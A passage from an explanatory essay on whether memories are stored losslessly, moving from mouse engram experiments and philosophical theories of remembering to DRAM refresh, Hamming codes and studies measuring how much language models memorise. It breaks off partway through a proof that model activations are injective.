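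Ryan's team repeated the procedure with mice that received anisomycin right after exploring the harmless chamber. When these mice went back, fewer of their tagged cells became active than in untreated mice, which suggests that they had partly lost the memory. Yet after receiving shocks combined with light, they froze in that chamber but not in another one. Mice that received the shocks without the light froze in neither chamber. The surviving trace was therefore specific to the harmless chamber.

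The false memory also shows that freezing is evidence of a trace linking a place to danger, but not evidence that the trace is accurate. The experiment rewrote a memory by adding something false without removing what was already there. The mice could not have feared the right chamber if they had lost the memory of what it was like.

### Strength and wiring

Most neuroscientists had expected a lasting memory to depend on strengthened connections between neurons. In the mice that received salt water, the tagged cells did have stronger incoming connections than their untagged neighbours, and more dendritic spines, the small bumps on which neurons receive most of these connections. The amnesic mice showed neither difference.

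But even after anisomycin, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect with tagged cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus, than with untagged cells there. Ryan's team proposed that the pattern of connections stores the information, while the strength of the connections determines how easily a natural cue can retrieve it. Ryan writes that changes in strength let an animal make memories more or less accessible without "losing them entirely".

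The measurements don't fully establish this. The researchers measured the strength of connections where signals enter the dentate gyrus, and the light acted on the cells just after that point. Weak connections there would explain why the light triggered recall and the chamber didn't, whatever form the memory takes further on. Some of the information could lie in the strength of later connections, which the researchers didn't report. They point out that the injected drug should have affected those regions too, but its effect may have been smaller there.

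Experiments on learned fear of a tone give more reason to doubt that the memory survives amnesia. Ryan's team tagged cells in the lateral amygdala during tone-and-shock training, and shining light on those cells restored freezing after anisomycin. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, researchers instead stimulated the nerve fibres that carry sound into the lateral amygdala. After complete amnesia for the tone, light on these fibres didn't bring the fear back, and the researchers concluded that the trace no longer existed in that circuit. Mice that lost one fear memory kept a linked one that partly depended on the same cells.

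The two results may be compatible. Switching on amygdala cells that took part in a frightening experience could produce fear even if the brain had lost the link between those cells and the tone. Stimulating the sound fibres tests the link itself. The degree of amnesia also differed. Ryan's team found that natural cues still reactivated some of the tagged cells in their treated mice, and thought the amnesia had probably been incomplete. A moderate treatment may weaken access while a severe one destroys the trace, but testing this would require varying the severity while using the same kind of stimulation.

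### Forgetting without a drug

Light has also brought back memories that mice had lost naturally. Young mice, like young children, forget most of their early experiences. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged cells in 17-day-old mice as the mice learned to fear a chamber where they received shocks. At nine weeks old, these mice froze when light activated the tagged cells, while mice that had been in the chamber without shocks did not.

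Even a memory that lasts less than a day can leave a trace. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* describes mice that briefly learned where some objects were. By the next day, they normally no longer noticed if one had moved. When light stimulated the cells that had been active during learning, the mice explored the moved object more. Davis's hotel-room number may be a less clear case than it seems, although a day is far short of 30 years.

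*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a review of similar experiments in mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, notes that the light also changes the activity of untagged neurons nearby, so improvements may not come only from the tagged cells. Comparing trained mice with unshocked ones largely addresses this problem. The review also concludes that memory loss in early Alzheimer's disease comes from impaired retrieval, not erased traces.

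Failed retrieval can't explain all the memory loss in the disease, because no cue can bring back a memory if all the cells that held it have died. Davis describes asking his mother where her own mother had been born, a question she could still answer after she no longer recognised him. By the age of 90 she couldn't answer it, and a brain scan showed severe loss of the cortex.

Some human amnesias separate storage from retrieval more clearly. In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly can't form new memories and loses access to some old ones, usually for less than a day. The old memories mostly return, so the brain had kept them, but the person generally doesn't regain memories of the attack itself. *An "Engram-Centric" Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* attributes the missing memories of the attack to a failure to form new traces, and the temporary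 loss of older memories to a failure to activate existing ones.

### "Most if not all"

In *Rethinking Memory Impairments* (2025), Alfei, Miller, Ryan and Urcelay bring together many of these findings and argue that the right cues can restore most, if not all, of the memories that researchers have disrupted just after learning or after a reminder. In their account, the original memory survives, but what the animal experiences during that period creates new learning that interferes with it, so the animal can then retrieve it only with particular cues.

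Miller and Louis Matzel had already argued, in *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, that amnesia results at least partly from a retrieval problem. They suggested that connections store a memory within milliseconds, which would leave little time for an amnesic treatment to prevent storage. They also thought the dispute was partly about words. Ryan's treated mice "have" the memory if that means their brains contain the information, but not if it means they can use it in the chamber where they learned it.

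The Psychonomic Society's *A reconsideration of reconsolidation* points out that competition between an old memory and a new one would explain the results of typical experiments on reminder-dependent amnesia as easily as reconsolidation does.

The best recent evidence on the other side is *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting* (An, Yang and Wang, 2026). Mice learned where two objects were, then spent half an hour exploring a new chamber full of things such as LEGO blocks. Those that explored it within two hours of learning had forgotten the locations the next day, while those that explored it four hours after learning remembered them. Anisomycin similarly impaired memory when given one hour after learning, but not when given after four.

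An and colleagues also recorded which neurons in the hippocampus were active together. In mice that returned to their home cages, about 48% of the links from training reappeared in the test. In the mice that forgot, fewer reappeared, and neurons from the new chamber had joined the central group. Silencing the hippocampus during the exploration prevented the forgetting. An and colleagues argue that the new experience disrupted the trace as it stabilised, so the forgetting was more than a failure of retrieval.

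The timing is hard to explain by competition alone, since the LEGO chamber was equally distracting at two hours and at four. But the recordings can't settle whether the memory was erased or couldn't be reached. The researchers recorded the mice during an attempt at retrieval, and a mouse that retrieved the wrong memory would also show fewer of the original links and more from the new chamber. Changed links don't necessarily mean a lost memory, either. More than half of the original links failed to reappear in mice that still remembered, and Zaki and Cai (2024), in *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, review other evidence that the activity behind a memory shifts over time.

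Human studies suggest that some lost memories are erased and others cannot be reached. *The Role of Consolidation in Interference-Based Forgetting* reports experiments that separately estimated how likely people were to store an item and to retrieve it. Postponing the interfering material improved retrieval but not storage. In later experiments, resting quietly after learning improved storage compared with using social media or studying other words. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a statistical model about what it means when an item is not retrieved on any test.

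Studies of misinformation also leave both possibilities open. McCloskey and Zaragoza found that misled witnesses did about as well as others when the false answer wasn't among the choices, but later studies sometimes found that misled people did worse. In *Forgetting*, Loftus describes one such study with preschool children and stories, and another with adults and nature scenes. The misinformation might have changed the original memory, or it might have made that memory harder to retrieve because the same cue now brings several things to mind.

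Alfei and colleagues have the stronger evidence that many amnesias are failures of retrieval, because lost memories have been recovered many times. The claim that "most if not all" amnesias are retrieval failures is harder to support. Schroyens and colleagues complained that defenders of reconsolidation could explain away any experiment in which amnesia failed to appear. Defenders of retrieval failure can likewise explain away a memory's failure to return by saying that nobody has found the right cue. To make their claim testable, they would need to say beforehand which cue should work and accept its failure as evidence against the claim.

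### The surgeon's electrode

Some people have gone further and claimed that the brain keeps everything. The Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake, stimulating the surface of the brain to find out what he could safely remove. Some patients heard music or seemed to relive a scene. Penfield took this as evidence that the brain keeps a permanent record of conscious experience.

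In 1980 Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus asked people whether everything they learned was stored permanently. About 84% of those with training in psychology said yes, compared with 69% of the others. Many cited Penfield's work, hypnosis or their own experience of suddenly remembering something.

The Loftuses found that the evidence didn't support this confidence. Penfield had stimulated the temporal lobes of 520 patients, and only 40 reported such experiences, often just a voice or a tune. One woman heard a mother calling her child and placed the scene in her neighbourhood. When Penfield stimulated the same spot again, she placed the scene in a lumberyard, although she said she hadn't been around lumberyards much. She may have been imagining a scene, as people do in dreams.

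Penfield also had no record of what his patients had lived through, so he couldn't check their reports. Ryan's team knew what the mice had experienced because they had arranged it, and they had a comparison group that never received a shock. Even if all of the patients' reports had been accurate, a few recovered scenes would be weak evidence about how much of the rest of a person's life is stored.

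Faster relearning is better evidence that forgotten material leaves a trace. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later measured how much less time he needed to relearn them. He saved about 58% of the time after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. In the 1970s Thomas Nelson found savings even for items people could no longer recognise. Animals also relearn extinguished fears quickly, and *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* lists this among the standard ways of showing that the original learning survived.

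Yet the savings shrank from 58% to 21%. This could mean that the trace was fading or getting harder to reach. Either way, saving a fifth of the effort doesn't require a nearly complete record.

### Odd or even

A person may partly recover a memory even when most of it has been erased. For example, someone learns a three-digit code, 417, and forgets it. There are 1,000 possible codes, so the original held about 10 bits. When asked to choose between 417 and another code picked at random, the person is right 75% of the time over repeated tests. They may have kept only one bit, the fact that the code was odd, and lost the other nine. They would then choose correctly whenever the other code was even and guess whenever it was odd, which gives 75% overall.

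The evidence from the mice that froze under blue light is similarly limited. The comparison with unshocked mice shows that they retained information about whether they had been shocked, and the false-memory experiment shows that they retained enough to tell one chamber from another. But the researchers couldn't tell from freezing whether the mice remembered the chamber's smell or the number of shocks.

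Repeated tests can raise the estimate of the least a person must have stored. In the virtual-reality study, people recalled different events at different tests, so they must have stored more than any one test revealed, though not necessarily every event.

To prove that storage was lossless, researchers would have to show that any difference in the original would have changed what a person recalled. They can do this for three-digit codes, because they know every possible code and people who recall many codes exactly are unlikely to be guessing. Nobody can list every possible afternoon at the beach. Even if someone recalled every detail a researcher asked about, a slightly different afternoon might have left the same memory trace.

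## What philosophers and scientists mean by a stored memory

Neuroscientists who look for a lost memory assume that an experience leaves a trace in the brain and that remembering uses that trace. Some philosophers think a person can remember an event without any trace of it, and a few scientists deny that brains store information at all. If either group is right, it matters much less whether traces are lossless.

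An invented case shows the differences. Nora had dinner with her friend Sam five years ago. Sam ordered mussels, and a waiter spilled wine on Sam's sleeve. Last year Nora described the evening to her sister, and her brain stored the retelling. The original trace of the dinner has since disappeared. Today Nora describes the dinner correctly, but only because of the trace left by the retelling. Does she remember the dinner?

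### Kent's accident

The most influential theory comes from a 1966 paper by the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, lists their conditions for remembering an event:

- The person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy.
- The person observed the event.
- That experience helped to produce a state, or a series of states, in the person, which finally helped to produce the present representation.

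The third condition makes this a causal theory, and Martin and Deutscher tightened it to exclude cases like the following. Kent tells his friend Gray about an accident he was in, then loses all memory of it in a second accident. Gray tells him the story. Later Kent forgets that he heard it from Gray and believes he remembers the first accident. His experience of that accident did cause this belief, by way of Gray, but Kent has relearned the story and doesn't remember the accident. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the causal chain to run through something the experience produced inside Kent, which most philosophers now call a memory trace.

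They also thought a trace had to match the experience in structure, as the grooves of a record match the sound. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*, take this to mean that the trace must hold at least as much information as the person recalls. This condition rules out additions but allows almost any amount of loss. If Nora noticed 1,000 details of the dinner, her brain stored 20 and she can recall 5, she meets the condition. She would fail it if she came up with 21, even if the extra one were true.

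Later preservationists, who think remembering passes on stored content, keep this asymmetry. When philosophers say that memory preserves the past, they mostly mean that it adds no content. In Bernecker's version of preservationism, someone who once remembered receiving a bicycle may later remember only receiving a gift. Bernecker still counts the result as a memory, although the change is many-to-one (a watch would also have become "a gift"), but he doesn't allow new content. Michaelian and Robins also mention a stricter view, on which the recalled content must be identical to the experience, and dismiss it because it leaves no room for forgetting. That view is closest to the "vastly nonlossy" memory of Maguire and colleagues.

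Whether Nora remembers depends on how one reads "a series of states". Langland-Hassan takes the tightened condition to rule out a trace produced long after the event, and Nora's trace from last year was produced four years too late. Bernecker requires only an unbroken chain of traces, so on his account she remembers. The chain has to stay inside her head, because otherwise it could pass through Gray's.

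Bernecker's reading seems better, because even an undisturbed trace may not stay the same physical thing. Rugg and Renoult (2025), in *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*, cite an estimate that the dendritic spines in a mouse's hippocampus are completely replaced every three to six weeks. If anything similar happens in people, the spines that first held Nora's memory were gone long before she spoke to her sister. A pattern can outlast its parts, as a football club outlasts its players, but every old memory then depends on a series of physical states. If we accept that series when the brain is only repairing itself, it would be odd to reject it because some of the changes happened during recall.

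### A one-year-old record of a five-year-old dinner

The neuroscientists Rugg and Renoult hold a looser causal theory. In their view, a memory has to depend on a past event and would not exist without it, but it can also contain general knowledge. They think people often store a memory again when they retrieve it, so an old memory may depend on a chain of traces. Nora's trace is one year old, though the dinner was five years ago. If a scanner could detect the brain activity that returns when she recalls the dinner, that activity would presumably resemble her brain activity during last year's retelling more than her brain activity at the dinner.

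Rugg and Renoult accept that repeated changes might eventually break the chain, but their definition makes it hard to say when. Suppose Nora's retellings aren't exact. She starts with 20 details, each remaining detail has a 5% chance of being lost in each retelling, and she fills the gaps with what usually happens when she eats with Sam. After 14 retellings, about half of the original details remain. After 60, less than one remains on average. Her story is still the same length, and much of it may be true, but she is now describing a typical evening with Sam.

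Yet she would have no story to tell if that dinner hadn't taken place, so the memory still depends on the event. But it no longer contains information that distinguishes that dinner from others. Rugg and Renoult treat the causal link as necessary but not sufficient, and say that how strong it needs to be is unresolved.

### Remembering without a trace

Kourken Michaelian drops the requirement of a trace. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) describes the simulation theory, in which remembering an event means imagining it through a reliable process, one that tends to produce mostly accurate representations. The process may use information from the event but doesn't have to.

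The argument starts from the finding that people partly rebuild their memories when they recall them. The same process may be at work whether most, a little or none of what someone recalls comes from the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why keeping some content, however little, should distinguish a real memory from an apparent one.

Michaelian adds that a surviving trace isn't enough for remembering. A patient with a damaged memory system might invent a whole day and get only his wife's dress right, because of a genuine trace. Nobody would say he remembers the day. So causal theorists must also require reliability. Michaelian thinks the trace is then unnecessary, because people can perhaps imagine the future reliably without any trace of it.

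Recall can be reliable without preserving any information about the event. Suppose Nora has lost her memories of both the dinner and the retelling. She knows that Sam orders mussels nine times out of ten, so she pictures him eating mussels. Over many such dinners she would be right 90% of the time, but her answer carries no information about that evening, because she would picture mussels whatever he had ordered. In Geiger and Kubin's terms, the uncertainty about Sam's order is 0.47 bits both before and after she answers.

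This is a reason to be careful with evidence from accurate recall. People may have guessed some of the details they got right about the staged art tour, although an unusual tour gave them less to guess from than a dinner with an old friend would have.

Langland-Hassan objects that the simulation theory counts too much as remembering. He has had the same running shoes for two years and can easily picture himself tying them. If his exercise log shows that he ran 459 days ago, the theory seems to imply that he can now remember tying his shoes that day. Michaelian could accept this, since he is trying to describe how memory works, not how people use the word "remember". But the theory also has to explain why someone who went to the supermarket this morning can describe the visit, while someone who knows the shop equally well but stayed at home cannot. The obvious explanation is that the first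 person stored something from the visit.

The theories disagree about two of the following four versions of Nora's story. In all four she describes the dinner correctly and believes she remembers it.

| Where her description comes from | Causal theory, one trace made at the dinner | Causal theory, chain of traces | Simulation theory (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace from the dinner | Remembers | Remembers | Remembers |
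| The trace from her own retelling | Doesn't remember | Remembers | Remembers |
| Her sister, whose account she repeats | Has relearned it | Has relearned it | Has relearned it |
| Her knowledge of other dinners with Sam | Imagines it | Imagines it | Remembers, if the process is reliable |

The third row is not fully settled. In 2016 Michaelian distinguished relearning from remembering by whether the person contributes any of the content. According to Langland-Hassan, Michaelian has since come to think the two should not be distinguished.

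### Juice, radio and fruit

The philosopher Sarah Robins thinks both sides have trouble explaining why people remember seeing "sleep" on a list that contained only related words, such as "bed" and "dream". In her example, people correctly say that "juice" was on the list and "radio" wasn't, but many also wrongly say that "fruit" was. Robins (2016) calls this misremembering, an error people can make only if they have kept something from the event. If Nora said that Sam had spilled the wine himself, she would be misremembering, because she probably wouldn't have mentioned wine if she had kept nothing.

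Robins argues that people who see memory as an archive can't explain why someone who stored the list would accept "fruit". People who think memory keeps only general knowledge can't explain why the same person rejects "radio", since the list is what makes "fruit" more likely than "radio". She therefore proposes a hybrid view, in which the brain keeps separate traces of particular events and uses them to construct a memory at retrieval.

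Her first objection works only against an archive that keeps full copies. If people store roughly "words about fruit", as Nagy and colleagues' work on compression suggests, they should accept "juice" and "fruit" about equally often and reject "radio", and they do. What they store is still a record of that list, though a very lossy one.

Michaelian replies that the simulation theory can accept all of this. On that theory, successful remembering doesn't always draw on retained information, but misremembering might always do so. Robins's example therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that people keep information about particular events that they misremember. To find out whether they also keep information about events they remember correctly, researchers can ask about something that nobody would guess. If Sam had steak for once and Nora says "steak", general knowledge of his habits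 can't explain her answer.

Felipe De Brigard, another philosopher, describes memory as one use of a system that constructs possible past events, including events that might have happened but didn't. De Brigard writes that when the system sometimes gets the past wrong, it "is doing what it is supposed to do". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory implies that some memories draw on no trace of the event. Michaelian thinks the theory may be compatible with the view that remembering always requires a causal link through changed connections between neurons. On either reading, the system can lose detail without malfunctioning, because its function is not to keep records.

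### Two dinners in two connections

The causal theory also runs into trouble if one trace serves several events. Langland-Hassan cooked saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He first made steel-cut oatmeal three months ago and has made it about once a week since, but he can't remember the first time. He calls this forgetting through repetition. If each breakfast had left its own trace, his brain would store a dozen nearly identical traces that it could not tell apart, which seems pointless. He thinks the breakfasts have all shaped a single trace, much as a theatre company reuses one set for every kitchen scene.

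This is easier to imagine if memories are stored in the strengths of connections, because many memories can then share the same connections. Suppose a toy network with two connections stores the number of guests at two dinners Nora has had with Sam's family, 3 at an Italian restaurant and 5 at a French one. The first connection has an input of 1 for any dinner with Sam. The second has an input of 1 for the Italian restaurant and −1 for the French one. To recall the number of guests, the network multiplies each input by the strength of its connection and adds the results. With strengths of 4 and −1, it gives 4 − 1 = 3 for the Italian dinner and 4 + 1 = 5 for the French one.

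The network recalls both numbers exactly, although neither connection is specific to one dinner, so sharing connections does not in itself lose information. But if the cue is only "a dinner with Sam", with an input of 0 for the restaurant, the network outputs 4, and no other connection strengths would change this output while keeping both original ones. If both dinners had been at the Italian restaurant, their cues would have been identical, and the best compromise would have been 4 guests, which was the number at neither dinner. Something similar may have happened to the memory of the oatmeal.

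Robins argues that shared traces deprive the causal theory of its main advantage, because a trace shaped by many events can't show which of them a person is remembering. The toy network suggests that this depends on how much the cues differ. When they differ enough, the network gives a separate answer for each event, and someone could check that the Italian answer is 3 because of the Italian dinner. When the cues are the same, the network loses the information about which dinner was which, and no theory of remembering can recover it.

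### What the jay has to know

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks that memories are not stored in the strengths of connections between neurons. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and Adam King argue that a brain must be able to write a value somewhere, find it again and pass it to whichever process needs it. Engineers call this kind of store addressable.

Their case rests on what animals can work out. In experiments that Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998, scrub jays hid worms and peanuts. Birds that had learned that worms rot looked for the worms after 4 hours and for the peanuts after 124 hours. The birds seem to know what they hid, where and how long ago, and to compare that time with how long worms stay fresh. A brain with a separate circuit ready for every combination of 100 places, 10 foods and 100 times would need 100,000 circuits. Storing the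 three values separately takes about 17 bits, but the brain must then be able to fetch the values and use them together.

Gallistel objects that different experiences can produce the same connection strength. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, three pairings of tone and shock produce the same strength whether the shock comes 10 or 20 seconds after the tone, so nobody could work out the delay from the strength. Yet animals learn delays, as the rats did when Tavares and colleagues changed the timing of their reward.

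This is a good argument against storing a memory in the strength of a single connection, but a weaker one against storing it in a pattern of strengths. Some connections could grow stronger after short delays and others after long ones, just as two strengths were enough for two dinners. It is harder for Gallistel's opponents to explain how the rest of the brain would read a delay from such a pattern and do arithmetic with it.

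Gallistel's account also has a gap, because neuroscientists have not found an addressable store in the brain. He has suggested that it may lie in molecules inside neurons. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues reported that single cells in the cerebellum, a region that helps to time movements, could learn to pause after a particular interval, apparently without relying on changed connections. This supports the idea that a cell can store a duration, but it falls far short of showing that the brain has a store in which a jay could look up where it hid its worms.

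The two views imply different kinds of loss. In an addressable store, until space runs out, the brain can add new values without making the old ones less exact. Most of the loss would come from selecting what to write. If memories share connections, learning something new can damage an old memory, even if the person hasn't recalled it in the meantime.

### A drawing of a dollar bill

The psychologist Robert Epstein denies that the brain stores memories. In *The Empty Brain* (2016) he argues that people describe the brain as storing and retrieving information only because they are used to computers. He asked a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, and then to draw it again with a bill in front of her. She had seen bills all her life, but the second drawing was far more detailed. Epstein concluded that her brain held no picture of a dollar bill to copy.

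But her first drawing was recognisably of a dollar bill, as we would expect if her brain had stored a little about it. The experiment is evidence against a lossless copy, but not against storage. Epstein accepts that learning a song changes the brain in an orderly way that later allows the person to sing it. If different songs cause different changes, and these lead to different singing, then the changed brain carries information about which song the person learned. Measuring that information in bits requires only a dependable relation between what a person learns and what they later do, not files or symbols inside the head.

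Others have raised the same doubt more carefully. Wittgenstein suggested that remembering can sometimes consist in doing or saying something, with no stored content to retrieve. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Engrams reconsidered*, a thesis supervised by Tomás Ryan, accepts that experiences leave lasting changes in the brain but argues that it is misleading to look there for computer-style memory or digital bits. O'Sullivan also warns that unless neuroscientists have a theory of what engrams are, they "may never know when they have been found". This is a fair criticism of engram research, but it does not apply to bits in the information-theory sense, because Geiger and Kubin's measure applies to any process with inputs and outputs.

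In Bertrand Russell's account of "mnemic causation", a past experience helps to cause a recollection directly, across the gap in time, with no trace in between. Bernecker rejects this and argues that an account of memory needs traces. Experiments on reminders also support the existence of traces. Doyère and colleagues used a drug that weakened rats' fear of one tone but not their fear of another, which is hard to explain unless the drug acted on something that each experience had left in the brain.

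### Which views can absorb reconsolidation

Reconsolidation, if it happens, poses the most difficulty for the view that a trace forms during the event and stays more or less unaltered until recall. But Langland-Hassan, who would welcome a good argument against the basic causal theory, notes that reconsolidation may be compatible with it, since a trace could change many times and still be a trace of only one event. Bernecker's chain of traces also allows for such changes, provided that they only remove content.

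Additions are harder for Bernecker to account for. If the reminder in the blue-basket experiments caused the brain to add a spoon from the second set to the memory of the first, Bernecker would have to say that people don't genuinely remember the spoon as part of the first set. That is reasonable, since they never saw it there. But if most old memories have gained additions, he would also have to say that very few of them are wholly genuine, which is harder to accept.

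The simulation theory is compatible with reconsolidation, but it would be equally compatible with its absence, so the experiments provide little support for it. They also leave the dispute over the form of storage mostly unaffected. An addressable store allows rewriting, although Gallistel would need to explain why reading a value should sometimes put it at risk. Reconsolidation fits connection strengths more naturally, because they change with use. In the toy network, correcting the Italian dinner from 3 guests to 4 changes both strengths, to 4.5 and −0.5, but the network still returns 5 for the French dinner. With more similar cues, the correction could have made that number wrong.

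Rugg and Renoult doubt that retrieval changes the content of old traces. They think the evidence from people fits at least as well with a new trace that forms beside the old one and competes with it. In a brain-scanning study by Kuhl and colleagues, people learned to associate a word with one picture, such as a face, and then with another, such as an object. When they correctly recalled the newer picture, their brains also showed activity typical of the older one, and they answered more slowly when that activity was stronger. But the analysis could distinguish only faces from objects, not one face from another, so people may have retained only the older picture's category.

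Rugg and Renoult also cite a 2025 study of rodents by Lei and colleagues, in which reminders led to a new group of engram cells that hardly overlapped with the original. If the same happens in people, a retelling would normally leave the first trace in place. Nora's case assumes that hers is gone. With a real person, researchers could try a cue from the dinner that wasn't in the retelling, such as a song that was playing in the restaurant. If the song brought back a true detail that the person had left out of the retelling and that they couldn't have guessed, the first trace would still be there.

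## How computers and language models store, recall and rewrite

Researchers have to infer from a person's behaviour whether an old memory trace survived a retelling, but engineers can inspect a computer's record before and after each reading. In some computer memories, each reading destroys the stored data, and the hardware then writes it back exactly.

### Reading that erases

From the 1950s to the 1970s, most computers kept their working data in magnetic cores, tiny rings that a current could magnetise in either of two directions, one for 0 and one for 1. To read a ring, the machine sent a current that pushed it towards 0. A ring that held 0 hardly changed, but a ring that held 1 flipped and sent a pulse down a sensing wire. Reading a ring always left it at 0, so the machine had to write a 1 back wherever it had detected a pulse.

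DRAM, the main memory of modern computers, works in a similar way. Each bit is stored as electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. Reading a bit lets the charge flow into a wire, where an amplifier detects from the small change in voltage whether the bit is 0 or 1. The amplifier then drives the wire to the full voltage for that value, which refills or empties the capacitor. The charge also leaks, so the computer reads and restores every bit, typically every 64 milliseconds. At that rate, a bit stored for a day is rewritten about 1.35 million times.

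The bit survives because the amplifier restores a cell holding a 1 to full charge at each refresh. Suppose the cell starts with one unit of charge and loses a fifth of it between refreshes. A circuit that copied the remaining charge would write back 0.8, then 0.64, and about 0.11 at the tenth refresh. The real circuit compares the charge with a threshold of, say, 0.5 and, because 0.8 is above it, writes back a full unit. The cell therefore still holds a 1 after ten refreshes or a million.

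This step is many-to-one, because charges of 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1. It keeps the bit but loses the exact charge. It can also make an error permanent. If the refresh comes after four intervals instead of one, the charge has fallen to 0.41, and the circuit writes a 0 that holds no trace of the original 1.

Error-correcting codes deal with bits that have already flipped. The best-known code, which Richard Hamming published in 1950, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word, and the data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The machine chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

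- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The data 1011 become 0110011. If a stray particle flips the fifth bit, the word becomes 0110111. Now the first and third groups contain an odd number of 1s. Their check bits are in positions 1 and 4, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the machine flips the fifth bit back.

The correction works only while at most one bit in the word is wrong, so the machine should check often. Suppose each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping on any day. Over 100 days, the chance of losing the data is about 0.2% if the machine corrects the word every day, and about 13% if it waits until the last day. Here frequent reading protects the record, which is the opposite of what Maguire and colleagues expected of a lossy memory.

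DRAM refresh and Hamming's code both depend on knowing in advance which states are valid. A DRAM cell should hold a full charge or none, and only 16 of the 128 possible seven-bit words are valid in Hamming's code. There is no such list for a memory of an afternoon at the beach, so nothing can restore the correct version when the memory changes.

### What the weights keep

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Its weights are billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on a vast amount of text, and they stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the numbers it calculates from the weights and the current text. Many systems also have the model write notes in ordinary words to keep information beyond the limit on how much text it can read at once. These three stores lose information in different ways.

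*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's weights can hold by training models on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Suppose a string takes 100 bits to write down, and the trained model gives it a probability of 1 in 2^30. A compression program that uses the model's predictions then needs only 30 bits, so the model must be storing the other 70. The total savings across all the strings rose as the training set grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

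They give the example of a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. At one bit per character and about four characters per token, the weights could store about one token in 2,000 exactly, with no space left for anything else.

The figure of 3.6 isn't universal. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different family of models. Even the highest estimates are far too low for a model to store its training text whole.

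Morris and colleagues found that language models trained on real text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full, then increasingly learn reusable patterns instead. General knowledge then fills the gaps in what the models stored, as it does for people who remember a list as "words about sleeping".

A language model memorises some texts far more completely than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 word for word. On average, Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, seemed to have memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in the collection from which these books came. But 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay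 in passages that it would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the model produced almost the whole book.

Repetition is probably part of the reason. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. The paper cites earlier estimates of the share they memorise, which range from 0.1% to 10%. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model.

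### Guessed, stored or out of reach

A model can also produce a passage from its training data without having stored it, just as Nora could correctly picture Sam eating mussels without remembering the dinner. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by testing a model on Wikipedia passages from before and after the end of its training data. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it correctly completed 7.5% of the older passages and almost 2% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memories could therefore have been good guesses. When it had to supply 50 tokens, correct guesses almost disappeared.

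For whole books, the team compared each book in the training data with a later book by the same author. They took the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage of the later book, and counted a passage of the earlier book as memorised only if its probability was higher. They first had to remove quotations from the later books. The newest *Hunger Games* novel, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen.

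By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The threshold for this book was a probability of about 10^−21, so a passage just above it counts as memorised even though the model, at a thousand attempts a second, would probably take nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce it.

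So the weights can hold a passage that ordinary prompts will almost never bring out, much as Ryan's amnesic mice held a fear memory that the training chamber couldn't bring back. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't treat a failure to extract a passage as evidence that the model never stored it. Their test has a weak point, because even a later book by the same author is an imperfect match, and a more predictable book would score higher for reasons unrelated to memory. But most of the evidence is far above the threshold. When the team required probabilities 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still qualified.

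A language model's memory of its training text is lossy, but recalling the text doesn't degrade that memory further. Generating text leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a model that recites the opening of *Harry Potter* a million times stores it just as it did before. Its output can still vary, because the program running it usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

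### Different prompts, different activations

In theory, a language model's activations may lose no information about its prompt. As the model processes a prompt, it calculates a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. It uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token. Many of the operations involved can turn different inputs into the same output, so researchers had often assumed that different prompts could produce the same hidden state.

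Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. "Injective" is another word for one-to-one. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take any two different prompts and fix the model's design. The distance between their final states then depends only on the weights, and it depends on them smoothly, in a sense that mathematicians call real-analytic.
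2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that it has no volume. With two weights, a and b, the two prompts might collide only where 3a = 2b, which is a line across a plane.
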